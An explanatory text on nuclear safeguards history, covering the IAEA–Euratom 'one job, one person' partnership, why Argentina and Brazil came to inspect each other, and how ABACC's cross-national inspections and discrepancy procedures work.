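Observing also took a lot of inspectors' time. Inspection effort is usually measured in person-days, each being one inspector working at a facility for one day, and an observer uses as many as the inspector being observed. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials, report in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA was spending 450 person-days a year at one plant that made low enriched uranium fuel, and about 650 and 400 at two MOX plants. They considered this far more than such plants needed. Fuel fabrication took up 60 per cent of the inspection effort under the agreement.

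The duplication went beyond inspections. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries, and the two officials assumed that Euratom took at least as many. Each body analysed its samples in its own laboratory, although about half the total number of samples would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

### One job, one person

A joint working group began looking for savings in September 1991. On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, António Cardoso e Cunha, signed the New Partnership Approach, which ended the observation regime and the joint teams. Under its central rule, "one job, one person", the two bodies would use only one inspector for any task that one could do, and quality checks would allow both to rely on the result. They would also share laboratories,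 equipment, research and training, and replace inspectors with instruments where they could.

At ordinary reactors that used no MOX fuel, the new scheme provided for a check of the annual stocktake, three shorter quarterly visits, and any inspections needed when spent fuel left the site. A single inspector from either body could make a quarterly visit. Euratom's staff could fit and remove the sealed camera units by themselves. Devices on the units recorded where they had been installed, to protect the IAEA against a switch, and officials from both bodies reviewed the results together in Luxembourg. At one MOX plant, the two bodies planned to have inspectors present four or five days a month instead of continuously.

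The IAEA's effort fell sharply:

| Where | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| All states under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |
| Low enriched uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First MOX plant | About 650 | 330 |
| Second MOX plant | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later |

The new approach was not the only cause of the drop from 3,000 to 1,200. Thorstensen and Chitumbo acknowledge that two large facilities had shut down. The research institute ODI attributes the fall in the number of inspections since 1992 mainly to the closure of large nuclear power plants.

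The figures for individual plants suggest that the approach still made a substantial difference. The three plants in the table saved 825 person-days, a little under half of the total reduction of 1,800. The first MOX plant was not fully operating, so some of its saving may have come from lower production. The other two plants saved 505 person-days, or 28 per cent of the total reduction. Person-days at the German plant fell by 86 per cent, mostly because the IAEA now made only the visits its own criteria required and sent one inspector to the interim ones.

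In 2000, Fischer credited the approach with a smaller reduction of nearly 25 per cent, but he was counting inspections rather than person-days. Sending one inspector instead of several cuts person-days without changing the number of inspections.

The IAEA used some of the savings to start safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. Operators also spent less time on inspections and no longer had to reconcile the conflicting demands of two inspectorates.

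### Partnership or delegation

Under "one job, one person", a Euratom inspector could take a measurement with no IAEA inspector present, so other countries could reasonably ask whether the IAEA was verifying anything. The Soviet Union had opposed self-inspection for years, and the arrangement looked like a way to bring some of it back to save money.

Blix told the June 1992 meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors that he expected member states to accept a genuine partnership with Euratom, but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". In a partnership, the IAEA would have access to all the information it needed, draw independent conclusions and meet its own safeguards goals, rather than take Euratom's word as it would under delegation.

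Who can test the evidence matters more than who collects it. Suppose a Euratom inspector replaces a camera unit at a reactor. If the IAEA can confirm that the unit was in the right place, that nobody tampered with it and that the recording is complete, it can judge the pictures for itself. If, after the same visit, it receives only a Euratom report that the pictures showed nothing unusual, it has delegated that judgement to Euratom.

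Partnership in this sense is hard to maintain because shared equipment can fail in a way that misleads both inspectorates at once, and a systematic error at a shared laboratory will affect both sets of results. Two separate measurements would be more likely to expose such faults. The technical safeguards were also incomplete in 1995, when engineers were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera systems. The IAEA accepted less independent evidence in return for large savings, and relied on quality checks to keep its conclusions independent.

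Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought elements of the approach could work elsewhere, provided the partner had the technical capability and the IAEA could still reach its own conclusions. Euratom had more than 30 years' experience, its own laboratories and a large staff. With a weaker regional body, the IAEA could rely on less of its partner's work and would have to check more.

### Integrated safeguards and present practice

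The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA wider access, and so another reason to reduce routine inspections. Euratom and its member states signed their versions in 1998, and these took effect in 2004. Södersten counts eleven member states that asked the Commission to collect the extra information the protocol requires for them, while others, including Sweden, Finland and Austria, send some of it directly to the IAEA.

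In January 2010 the IAEA and the Commission announced agreement on "integrated safeguards" for all the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities. Under this system, the IAEA combines its tools from the older agreements with those from the Additional Protocol and chooses the most efficient mix for each country. Once the IAEA has enough confidence that a state's nuclear work is entirely peaceful, it can inspect less often and less rigidly, as its head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen, explained in the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010).

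In 1992 the IAEA had saved inspection effort mainly by cutting duplication with Euratom. Under integrated safeguards, it could also inspect a country less because of what it had concluded about that country, including the apparent absence of secret plants, which Euratom's accounts could not establish.

The two bodies revised their partnership arrangements for the main types of plant to match. *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that in June 2011 they also set up a "reflection group" to look for ways for the IAEA to make better use of Euratom's work. The IAEA was by then moving towards planning its safeguards for each state as a whole, instead of plant by plant. The Commission suggested adding a regional concept, or at least regional factors, to this method, which was a much more modest request than the one for "equivalent" status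 in the 1960s. The IAEA would still decide how much to inspect, but it could give more weight to the existence of a strong regional inspectorate.

Euratom still keeps the nuclear material accounts and the IAEA still verifies them, but the old hostility is gone. At the IAEA's Board meeting in June 2026, the EU said it attached the "utmost importance" to the integrity of the agency's safeguards.

Södersten concludes that the IAEA won its struggle with Euratom and now stands at the top of a hierarchy. This is right about whose verification counts for the NPT, but Euratom kept its inspectors, its accounts and its direct authority over operators, and the IAEA still depends on all three.

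In the 1960s West Germany and Italy considered IAEA inspectors unnecessary because Euratom was already inspecting. Some commentators now argue that Euratom could cut back its inspections, because the IAEA also inspects and the risk of a European country secretly building a bomb is minimal. This argument is reasonable for most EU members but weaker for France, where the IAEA inspects very little, and for imported material, because Euratom has to assure foreign suppliers that buyers are respecting the conditions of sale.

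## Why Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors

In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Some of those plants had been secret a few years earlier, and both countries had refused for more than twenty years to join the NPT.

IAEA staff already inspected plants that Argentina and Brazil had built with foreign help, because the suppliers insisted on it. But both governments refused a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which would also have covered the plants they had built on their own.

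Former officials and scholars have given at least six explanations for the change. Some fit one stage but not the next, so the order of events matters.

### From secret plants to a joint agency

Much of the evidence comes from a March 2012 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, where seven retired diplomats and nuclear officials answered historians' questions with declassified documents in front of them. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. They warn that the witnesses tended to remember the cooperation as smoother than the records show. Both foreign ministries still cite the cooperation's success when they argue against more outside controls.

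Argentina and Brazil started their nuclear programmes in the 1950s. Between 1967 and 1979 their officials tried at least four times to draft a cooperation agreement, and failed each time. The main obstacle in the 1970s was a dispute over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná river, a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Argentina thought the dam would disrupt its ports and prevent it from building a dam of its own. The three countries settled the dispute in October 1979. Seven months later the military presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Jorge Videla and João Figueiredo, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

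By then both countries were secretly learning to enrich uranium. Enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Argentina's plant was at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil's navy ran the most successful of that country's several secret projects, and later built a plant at Iperó, near São Paulo.

| Date | Step | What the neighbour learned or saw |
|---|---|---|
| May 1980 | The military presidents sign the cooperation agreement | Whatever joint projects required |
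| November 1983 | Argentina announces that it can enrich uranium | A letter to Brazil's president shortly beforehand |
| November 1985 | The new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, declare their programmes peaceful | A joint working group, but no access to plants yet |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu | Argentina's enrichment plant, as a guest |
| September 1987 | Brazil announces that it can enrich uranium | A personal envoy to Alfonsín beforehand |
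| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Iperó | Brazil's enrichment plant, as a guest |
| November 1988 | Sarney visits Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires | A plant for separating plutonium, as a guest |
| 28 November 1990 | Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor agree on a Common System for accounting and control | Inspection in principle |
| 18 July 1991 | The two countries sign an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico | Inspection under a treaty, through ABACC |

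Only the last two steps involved inspection. The Argentine ambassador Carasales (1995) points out in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* that until 1989 none of the documents the two countries signed contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding". The two countries wrote instead of confidence and trustworthiness. Unlike a visiting president, who sees what the hosts choose to show, an inspector can take samples, compare them with the accounts and come back the next month.

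Argentina had long wanted more than visits. In August 1977 an American congressman, Paul Findley, travelled to both capitals to suggest that the two countries inspect each other outside the NPT. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the idea at once, but the Argentines kept returning to it. In March 1985 Alfonsín's government proposed a system of bilateral safeguards as an alternative to agreements with the IAEA. Brazil refused again and agreed only to a working group.

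For most of this period, then, Brazil was turning down Argentina's inspectors. A good explanation has to show why Brazil changed its mind between 1985 and 1990, as well as why the two governments got on.

At Guadalajara both countries promised to use all their nuclear material and plants only for peaceful purposes. They also gave up their long-claimed right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which were supposed to be useful for projects such as digging canals. They accepted that nobody could technically distinguish such a device from a bomb.

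### How far they were military rivals

Mutual inspection would be a striking achievement if Argentina and Brazil had each feared that the other was about to build a bomb. If neither was much afraid, the arrangement would be easier to explain but harder for other countries to copy.

Scholars disagree about why Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors, and Spektor (2015) sorts them into two schools in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*. The first sees a security dilemma, in which each state builds up its capabilities because it is unsure of the other's intentions, and both end up less safe. The second, which includes Redick and Wrobel, accepts that the armed forces distrusted each other but argues that neither country felt seriously threatened.

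The two countries' militaries distrusted each other. Argentina and Brazil had last fought a war in the 1820s, but in the 1970s their armed forces were still planning for another. Argentina had long avoided building roads in the region facing Brazil because it feared an invasion. In Brazil, according to the former foreign minister Luiz Felipe Lampreia, the military trained on the assumption that Argentina was the most likely enemy. In 1985, a month before the two civilian presidents first met, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

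Plans of this kind are weak evidence of fear, because armed forces need an imaginary enemy. Roberto Ornstein, a retired naval captain who ran international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, once commanded the "Brazilian" fleet in a war game, and his task was to sink the entire Argentine navy. He told the Rio meeting that such scenarios helped to justify the navy's budget, and asked whether Argentina should have planned for a war against Uruguay instead.

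The nuclear evidence suggests even less alarm. The enrichment plant that Argentina announced in 1983 used gaseous diffusion, which needs a lot of electricity to run the compressors that force uranium gas through barriers. A Brazilian diplomat studied the local electricity supply and concluded that it was too small to enrich uranium on a significant scale. Brazil had only eight working centrifuges at the time. An earlier one had exploded, so engineers tested the rest behind sandbags.

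A more serious test came in August 1986, when the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed that Brazil's air force had drilled two deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, apparently for nuclear tests. Brazil gave Argentina an unsigned note saying the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Argentina did not press the matter. Adolfo Saracho, then in charge of nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said relations were so good that "we did not ask for more".

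Argentina may have been too relaxed about Brazil. In a secret document of November 1984, Brazil's National Security Council listed nuclear explosives among the aims of the secret programme. The general who signed it later said the explosives would have been for engineering work, not a bomb. Mallea and colleagues found a few Brazilian officers who wanted nuclear weapons, but no sign that they had much influence.

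The political rivalry never developed into a nuclear one, according to the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), the organisers' summary of the Rio meeting. Similarly, policymakers from both countries at a 1998 workshop at Los Alamos, the American nuclear laboratory, thought cooperation had been possible because their security concerns about each other "were never overriding", according to Doyle's summary, *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*.

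The second school is more convincing about the 1980s, but the calm depended partly on how small both programmes were. Mallea and colleagues say they do not know how Brazil would have reacted to an industrial-scale Argentine plant. The Argentine-Brazilian experience shows that competitors with modest fears can come to inspect each other, but it is much weaker evidence about what enemies would do.

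### Discrimination and reciprocity

Both governments objected to the NPT because it allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons, largely free of inspection, while everyone else had to accept rigorous controls. They also saw nuclear technology as a route to development and status. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* calls the technology a passport to the "big boys' club" of world politics. Mutual inspection treated the two countries as equals, since each would inspect and be inspected on the same terms.

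The two governments took care to match each other's steps. Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant before announcing it publicly, and Brazil did the same four years later. After accepting an invitation to Pilcaniyeu, Sarney felt obliged to invite Alfonsín to a Brazilian enrichment plant. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised against it, fearing that one visit would lead to demands for more openness.

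Reciprocity also helps to explain Brazil's change of mind. Rubens Ricupero, the Sarney adviser sent to tell Alfonsín that Brazil had enriched uranium, recalled that Brazilian nuclear officials had been very hard to persuade while Argentina was ahead. Once Brazil could enrich uranium too, he said, "it was as if we had tied the game", and a freeze became easier to accept. The dates fit his account, since Brazil turned down mutual inspection in 1977 and 1985, when it was behind, and accepted it in 1990, after it had caught up. But much else had changed by then, including both presidents.

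Resentment of the NPT explains why the two countries rejected the treaty better than it explains why they trusted each other. India also complained that the treaty was discriminatory, but it did not open its plants to Pakistani inspectors.

The complaint also did not stop Argentina and Brazil from accepting obligations to the IAEA in December 1991 that were virtually the same as those under the NPT, even though the five nuclear-weapon states had kept their privileges. A government that cared above all about equal treatment would have stopped at the bilateral agreement signed in Guadalajara. The principle seems to have affected the form of the commitment more than its content, since they could accept the inspections without signing the treaty they had denounced.

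### The neighbour as the main audience

Carasales argues that between 1985 and 1988 the two governments wanted to reassure each other, and that calming the rest of the world was at most a welcome side effect. Each country had reason to want reassurance, because it would have had to live next to any bomb the other built.

Brazilian officials watched Argentina closely. At one meeting a technician wrote y = f(x) on a blackboard, where y was Brazil and x was Argentina, to show that Brazil's choices would depend on its neighbour's. Early in 1985 the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, asked Nazareth whether Brazil was prepared to react if the Argentines did "something unacceptable". Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat who worked on nuclear policy at the National Security Council, said Brazil's greatest concern was to know what Argentina was doing.

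Yet if neither side was very frightened, it is not obvious why they went beyond visits and letters, since inspectors cost money and may learn industrial secrets.

Carasales argues that the trust created by visits does not last. Alfonsín may have had good reason to trust Sarney, but both left office within a year of each other, and nobody could be sure of later presidents. A permanent inspectorate would outlast them. Mallea and colleagues also describe the inspections as protection against future leaders who might choose a different course. This is a good reason for inspection, but it already applied in 1985, when Brazil said no, so something else must explain the timing.

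Even in 1991, Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors only through a joint body, ABACC. According to Carasales, it would have been "too much" for either country to accept inspections by the other, but a body belonging to both was much easier to accept.

### What the engineers contributed

Another explanation is that Argentine and Brazilian scientists and engineers got to know each other through training abroad, IAEA meetings and technical exchanges, found that they had the same problems, and passed their confidence in each other on to the politicians. Political scientists call such a group an "epistemic community", meaning experts in different countries who share knowledge and ways of thinking.

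The heads of the two nuclear commissions, Carlos Castro Madero of Argentina and Hervásio de Carvalho of Brazil, had both been governors of the IAEA and were on excellent terms. Engineers could also judge the other side's intentions better than generals could. In 1974 Castro Neves, then a young diplomat in Buenos Aires, accompanied a Brazilian delegation to Atucha, Argentina's first nuclear power station. Brazilian specialists had supplied a list of questions, including how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, because fuel removed after a short time gives plutonium better suited to weapons. After five or six questions, the director told Castro Neves not to worry, because the Argentines were not building the bomb.

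The 1980 agreement gave the engineers some practical work:

- Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium for a year, then renewed the loan. Brazil paid the interest in uranium.
- Nuclep, a Brazilian manufacturer, made the base of the pressure vessel for Argentina's Atucha II reactor, after Argentina had put pressure on the German contractor, Siemens.
- Argentina offered a process for purifying uranium ore, but its geologists found that it would not work on the Brazilian deposit and told Brazil so.
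- Argentina sent metal tubes for use in Brazilian reactor fuel. The company that ran the reactor refused to test them because nobody had consulted it.

These projects gave each side some experience of the other's honesty, and sometimes of its disorganisation. But friendly engineers still kept secrets. Ornstein, who had known Castro Madero since childhood and worked under him as head of international relations, did not know for some time that the commission was building Pilcaniyeu. Castro Neves was sure that nobody in Brazil had known either.

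Nuclear officials did not always favour openness either. Nazareth argued against Alfonsín's visit to the Brazilian plant. The Brazilian agencies that ran the secret projects each supported safeguards for the other agencies but not for themselves. The navy was happy to have inspectors look at the air force's programme, and the air force recommended inspections for the nuclear commission.

Witnesses also tend to credit their own profession. Ornstein told the Rio meeting that the technical people had wanted to cooperate but the diplomats had delayed them. Retired diplomats at the same meeting remembered the Brazilian nuclear establishment being obstructive. The engineers probably did more to keep suspicion low than to bring about inspections. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist whom Mallea and colleagues quote, considers the two countries' nuclear arrangements more a symptom of growing trust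 than a cause of it.

### Civilians, soldiers and money

Argentina's generals gave up power in 1983 after losing the Falklands War, and Brazil's gave way to a civilian president in 1985. The new governments had a motive to open the nuclear programmes, since a secret programme is hard for a president to control. Inspections would create records, and a commitment to a neighbour would make it more embarrassing for officers to restart secret work. The Wilson Center's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Road to the NPT* credits the emerging system of mutual inspections with helping civilian leaders remove the military from the programmes.

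In Argentina, Alfonsín moved nuclear diplomacy to the foreign ministry, which had previously done little more than endorse the atomic energy commission's decisions. When the two presidents set up their joint working group in 1985, they put it under the foreign ministries, which most favored cooperation.

Brazil's president had more to gain from outside supervision, because the army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories. Castro Neves recalled that the air force spent money meant for uranium enrichment on decorating its commanders' offices.

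The cooperation began before the return to civilian rule. Military governments ended the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, partly because they disliked American nuclear policy more than they disliked each other. Brazil also did not accept inspectors as soon as civilian rule returned. Sarney had been elected vice-president by an electoral college and became president only because Tancredo Neves died before taking office. In Ricupero's view, Sarney could hardly have broken with the army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, if the general had strongly opposed nuclear cooperation with Argentina. It was riskier for Sarney to open the Brazilian forces' laboratories to regular inspection than to visit an Argentine plant and take credit as a statesman.

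Collor, who won a direct election in 1989, was in a much stronger position. He also had legal support, because Brazil's 1988 constitution allowed nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes. In September 1990 he went to Cachimbo and ceremonially closed one of the shafts. Two months later Brazil agreed to the Common System. This suggests that civilian authority over the armed forces mattered more than simply having a civilian government.

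Both countries were also running out of money, with large foreign debts and high inflation. Their finance ministries thought the nuclear programmes cost too much and frightened off investors. Mutual inspection was a way to spend less without losing face. Governments had often justified nuclear budgets by the need to keep up with the neighbour, and that argument became much weaker once the neighbour had slowed its own programme and let inspectors in to confirm it.

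The Stimson Center, which published Redick's study of the two programmes, attributes the policy reversal to domestic political change and better relations between the countries. These factors explain the change between 1985 and 1991 well, but not why Argentina and Brazil also accepted IAEA inspectors.

### Export controls and German conditions

The United States was already reluctant to supply Argentina or Brazil when it passed a law in 1978 restricting nuclear exports to countries without comprehensive safeguards. Argentina could not get enriched uranium for its research reactor or for one it was building in Peru. Under American pressure, West Germany withheld some of the enrichment and reprocessing technology that Brazil expected from a large 1975 nuclear agreement.

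Denial alone does not explain why the two countries opened up, because both at first responded to it, around 1980, with more secrecy. Argentina built Pilcaniyeu because it could not rely on American fuel, and kept it secret because it expected the United States to press it to stop the project. When an American embassy official came to look, the Argentines camouflaged everything and staged a false visit. Argentina also found other suppliers, buying enriched uranium from the Soviet Union and, for some of its reactors, heavy water from China.

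Export controls had more effect at the end of the decade, when there were fewer alternatives and neither government could afford to develop everything at home. In 1990 West Germany announced that it would make comprehensive safeguards a condition of new nuclear exports. This was serious for both countries because German firms had designed Argentina's Atucha reactors and supplied Brazil's main reactor programme. A few months later, Menem and Collor agreed to negotiate with the IAEA.

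The timing suggests that foreign pressure played a part, but doesn't prove it. Carasales thought such pressure had some influence but found no evidence that it was a major cause. As an Argentine ambassador, he may have been reluctant to say that his government gave in to pressure. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their rules, did not make comprehensive safeguards a general condition of supply until 1992, after Argentina and Brazil had signed.

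Menem also wanted to align Argentina closely with the United States after a century of cool relations, and he knew that nuclear openness would please Washington.

The export argument, however strong it is, applies mainly to the IAEA agreement. West Germany asked for comprehensive safeguards, and inspections by Argentina and Brazil alone would not have met that condition.

### The shield, and why it was not enough

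The last explanation is that mutual inspection was a defence against outside pressure. Admiral Castro Madero reasoned in 1979 and 1980 that American pressure would keep growing and that other Western countries would follow. He thought Argentina and Brazil could best resist it by convincing the world that neither had a military programme, which they could do only by cooperating. Spektor finds the same motive in Brazil, where officials saw opening up slightly to Argentina as a way to resist joining the wider non-proliferation system.

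Findley, a US congressman, had made a similar case in 1977, arguing that bilateral inspections might ease suspicion in the United States and elsewhere. As the CIA began to report that neither country was working on a weapon, American diplomats came to think that a bilateral system might be enough of a guarantee. The US government was among the outsiders the shield was supposed to keep away, yet it later helped pay to train Argentine and Brazilian experts in nuclear accounting and verification.

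At a seminar in Montevideo in October 1989, most participants from outside Latin America still suspected that the cooperation was meant to distract attention from military intentions. By 1990, according to Carasales, policymakers in both countries had concluded that only verification tied to the global system would satisfy the international community. Outsiders could not tell whether a two-country inspectorate was thorough or the partners were covering for each other.

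The claim that Argentina and Brazil preferred mutual inspection to external scrutiny therefore needs qualifying. On 13 December 1991, less than five months after Guadalajara, they signed the Quadripartite Agreement, a comprehensive safeguards agreement with ABACC and the IAEA. The two presidents had already agreed to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA in the November 1990 declaration that created the Common System. They also promised then to take the steps needed to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, fully into force for both countries.

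Brazil never chose mutual inspection instead of the IAEA, since it refused both in 1985 and agreed to both in 1990. Argentina came closer to doing so when it proposed bilateral safeguards as an alternative to IAEA agreements in 1985, but it could not carry out that plan alone. Between 1985 and 1988 the two countries did prefer bilateral visits, advance notice and declarations to external verification, but these measures did not involve inspectors.

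Argentina and Brazil wanted to settle the rules between themselves before they let the IAEA in. They negotiated with the agency together, on the basis of their own Common System, and ABACC was a party to the agreement. This gave them more say than either would have had by signing the standard agreement alone, and it made outside inspection easier to defend at home, though an active lobby in Brazil still opposed the IAEA agreement.

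Argentina and Brazil resisted the NPT itself the longest. Argentina joined in February 1995, reasoning that it had already accepted the treaty's obligations and had no reason to stay out. Brazil argued that the treaty was unnecessary because its existing commitments already went further, and it did not join until September 1998.

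## How ABACC inspects

ABACC has a small office in Rio de Janeiro and no full-time inspectors. When a Brazilian plant is due for inspection, ABACC borrows a few Argentine engineers from their normal jobs to inspect it and write a report, after which they go home. Brazilian engineers inspect Argentine plants under the same arrangement.

The rules for ABACC's inspections come from the agreement that Argentina and Brazil signed at Guadalajara in July 1991, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/395.

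### Two governments, one office

A Commission governs ABACC and a Secretariat does the daily work. Each country appoints two of the Commission's four members. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that in 2022 each had chosen one person from the foreign ministry and one from a nuclear authority. The Commission approves the inspection rules, appoints the professional staff and draws up the list of qualified inspectors from names the two governments propose. It usually meets about three times a year.

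In 2021 the Secretariat had twelve professionals, six from each country, and ten support staff, according to ABACC's *Relatório Anual 2021*. The most senior Argentine and the most senior Brazilian swap the posts of Secretary and Deputy Secretary every year. The Guadalajara agreement, whose Portuguese text Böhlke reprints, gave the Argentine the first turn as Secretary because the headquarters are in Brazil. Below these two posts, officials work in pairs on operations, accounting, technical support, and planning and evaluation, so an Argentine official who handles a report on an Argentine plant has a Brazilian counterpart.

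Argentina and Brazil each pay half of ABACC's budget, which Dunlap put at about $5 million a year. In 2007 the budget limit was $3.3 million, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. The agreement requires only "equitable" funding, so the even split is customary. The split supports ABACC's claim to belong to neither side, but it also lets either government cripple the agency by not paying.

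The inspectors all work elsewhere in the nuclear sector and count as ABACC staff only during a mission. While on duty, they answer only to the Secretariat, not to their employers or governments. In 2021, 97 inspectors, 46 from Argentina and 51 from Brazil, worked a total of 1,136 inspector-days, or about 12 days each. If a full-time inspector works 220 days a year, that total equals the work of about five full-time inspectors.

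### The crossing rule

The agreement requires the Secretariat to send Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants. Euratom has no such rule, so the European Commission could send a West German inspector to a West German plant.

ABACC cannot afford its own laboratories, so it uses existing ones in Argentina and Brazil. Scientists in one country may analyse samples from the other. This is more reassuring than local analysis, because a government that wanted to hide something would find it easier to influence a laboratory at home.

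In 2021, 50 of the 75 sites under ABACC's inspection were in Argentina and 25 were in Brazil, but inspections are divided more evenly. There were 58 in Argentina and 60 in Brazil in 2009, and 65 in Argentina and 45 in Brazil in 2011. More than half of the Argentine sites are research laboratories, stores and similar sites. Brazil has three of the five enrichment plants, which are among the most sensitive sites in either country.

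Under the rule, each country lets a competitor's engineers look around its plants. The agreement forbids inspectors and staff to reveal industrial or commercial secrets, even after they leave ABACC. But each country punishes only its own nationals for revealing such secrets, wherever they do so. If an Argentine inspector gave details of Brazilian centrifuges to an Argentine company, Brazil would have to rely on Argentina to punish the inspector, even though the leak had helped Argentine industry.

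### What the Common System covers

The Common System is the set of accounting and control rules that ABACC applies in both countries. Its basic guidelines are in an annex to the 1991 agreement, and the two governments can change them only by amending the agreement. More detailed General Procedures govern records, measurements, transfers and inspections, and the Commission can update these as technology changes. Each plant has an Application Manual that sets out the measures for that site.

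The original General Procedures, from 1990, followed the IAEA's older rules for individual facilities. Argentina and Brazil rewrote them to match INFCIRC/153 after deciding to accept comprehensive safeguards, according to *30 years of ABACC*, by ABACC officials Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues. The General Procedures also require some things of operators and governments that the IAEA does not.

How often inspectors visit a plant depends mainly on the type and amount of material it holds and how quickly someone could turn that material into a weapon. ABACC also considers how well the plant measures its material, how easily people can reach it, and whether seals and cameras protect it.

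Submarine fuel is the largest exception. The agreement (English translation, United Nations 1992) treats nuclear propulsion as a peaceful use and preserves each country's right to it. While nuclear material is in use for propulsion, inspections of it, reporting and access to the accounts all stop. ABACC keeps a record of the material's quantity and composition, and inspections resume when the material returns to ordinary use.

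Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine, and ABACC representatives attended the signing of the first partial construction licence in November 2021. Argentina would know how much uranium the Brazilian navy had received for the vessel, but until the navy returned the fuel, Argentine inspectors could not check that the navy still had it.

### From briefing to report

Before ABACC inspects a fuel plant in Argentina, it already has the plant's accounts. The Argentine and Brazilian governments each send it lists of changes in stock, typically every month, and a full material balance and an itemised stocktake about once a year. In 2021 ABACC's Secretariat processed 509 accounting reports from the two countries.

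The Brazilian inspectors go first to the headquarters in Rio. The operations staff tell them which parts of the plant they will inspect, whether the plant is running, and whether earlier inspections left questions open. Together they settle what to measure and how many items to sample. The accounting staff supply working papers showing the stock at the last inspection, the changes since then, and the stock the inspectors should now find. The inspectors also pick up their seals, sampling flasks and measuring instruments.

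At the plant, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports that Argentina sent to Rio. This should reveal errors such as a shipment entered twice. They then count the fuel assemblies or containers and check their identification numbers. Following the sampling plan, they weigh some items and take radiation readings, which can show how enriched the uranium is without opening anything.

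Inspectors also test the operator's measuring equipment. If a scale consistently reads too high, the operator's records may match the measured weights even though the plant holds less uranium than they show.

Inspectors also collect samples for laboratory analysis. They take small amounts of nuclear material to measure its exact uranium content and enrichment, and they take swipe samples. In enrichment plants, the uranium is in a gas called uranium hexafluoride. ABACC developed a way to sample this gas with alumina pellets, which is quicker and less intrusive than the older method. The timeline in ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* dates the new method's introduction to 2024.

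Before leaving, the inspectors examine the seals, replace them where necessary, and review the camera recordings.

Operators usually know when inspectors are coming. But in November 2006 ABACC and the IAEA made their first unannounced inspection of Brazil's commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Since 2008 fuel plants in Argentina and Brazil have also had random inspections at short notice. An operator who can't predict the date has less time to borrow material or alter the accounts.

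The inspectors return to Rio to write their report. They must state which discrepancies they resolved, whether the planned checks were adequate, and what ABACC should do next. The report must be detailed enough for someone else to follow up, because the inspectors will soon be back at their normal jobs. The permanent staff then make their own evaluation and send the conclusions to the national authority of the inspected country, in this case Argentina.

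### When the figures do not match

Now suppose that the Brazilian inspectors count 198 fuel assemblies where their papers lead them to expect 200. The likeliest explanation is a clerical error, or that someone has moved two assemblies to another part of the site. If the operator can produce the missing record and the inspectors find the assemblies, the matter ends there. Otherwise it moves up through ABACC to the two governments:

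| Stage | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Inspectors | They try to resolve it, record the result and recommend further action |
| Follow-up | Secretariat | It investigates, more urgently if the material or the plant is sensitive |
| Anomaly | Commission | It informs the country concerned, which must correct the situation |
| Non-compliance | Commission | It informs both governments |
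| Dispute | The two governments | They negotiate through diplomatic channels |
| Serious breach | The other government | It may suspend or end the agreement, and must notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States |

Marzo and colleagues describe a process in which an unresolved discrepancy can become an anomaly, and the Secretariat reports every anomaly to the Commission. The text of the 1991 agreement is stricter, requiring the Secretariat to tell the Commission immediately about any discrepancy in a country's records that it finds when evaluating an inspection.

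The Commission could easily deadlock, because it has two members from each country. The agreement provides no voting rule, casting vote or outside arbitrator, and leaves the Commission to write its own rules of procedure. If Argentina's members blamed the two assemblies on a clerical error and Brazil's members disagreed, the Commission might never declare a violation. The governments would then have to settle the matter by diplomacy.

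ABACC also has very little power to enforce a finding. Argentina would have to correct the problem, but the agreement sets no deadline and provides no penalty. The European Commission penalised the operator at Lingen directly, but ABACC has no power to do this.

Brazil could still act without the Commission's approval. A serious breach by one country entitles the other to suspend the agreement, wholly or in part, or to end it. The agreement does not define "serious" or require a finding by the Commission first, so Brazil could make up its own mind. The drawback is that ending the agreement would also end Brazilian inspections of the plant that Brazil was worried about. (Either country may also leave without giving a reason, on six months' notice.)

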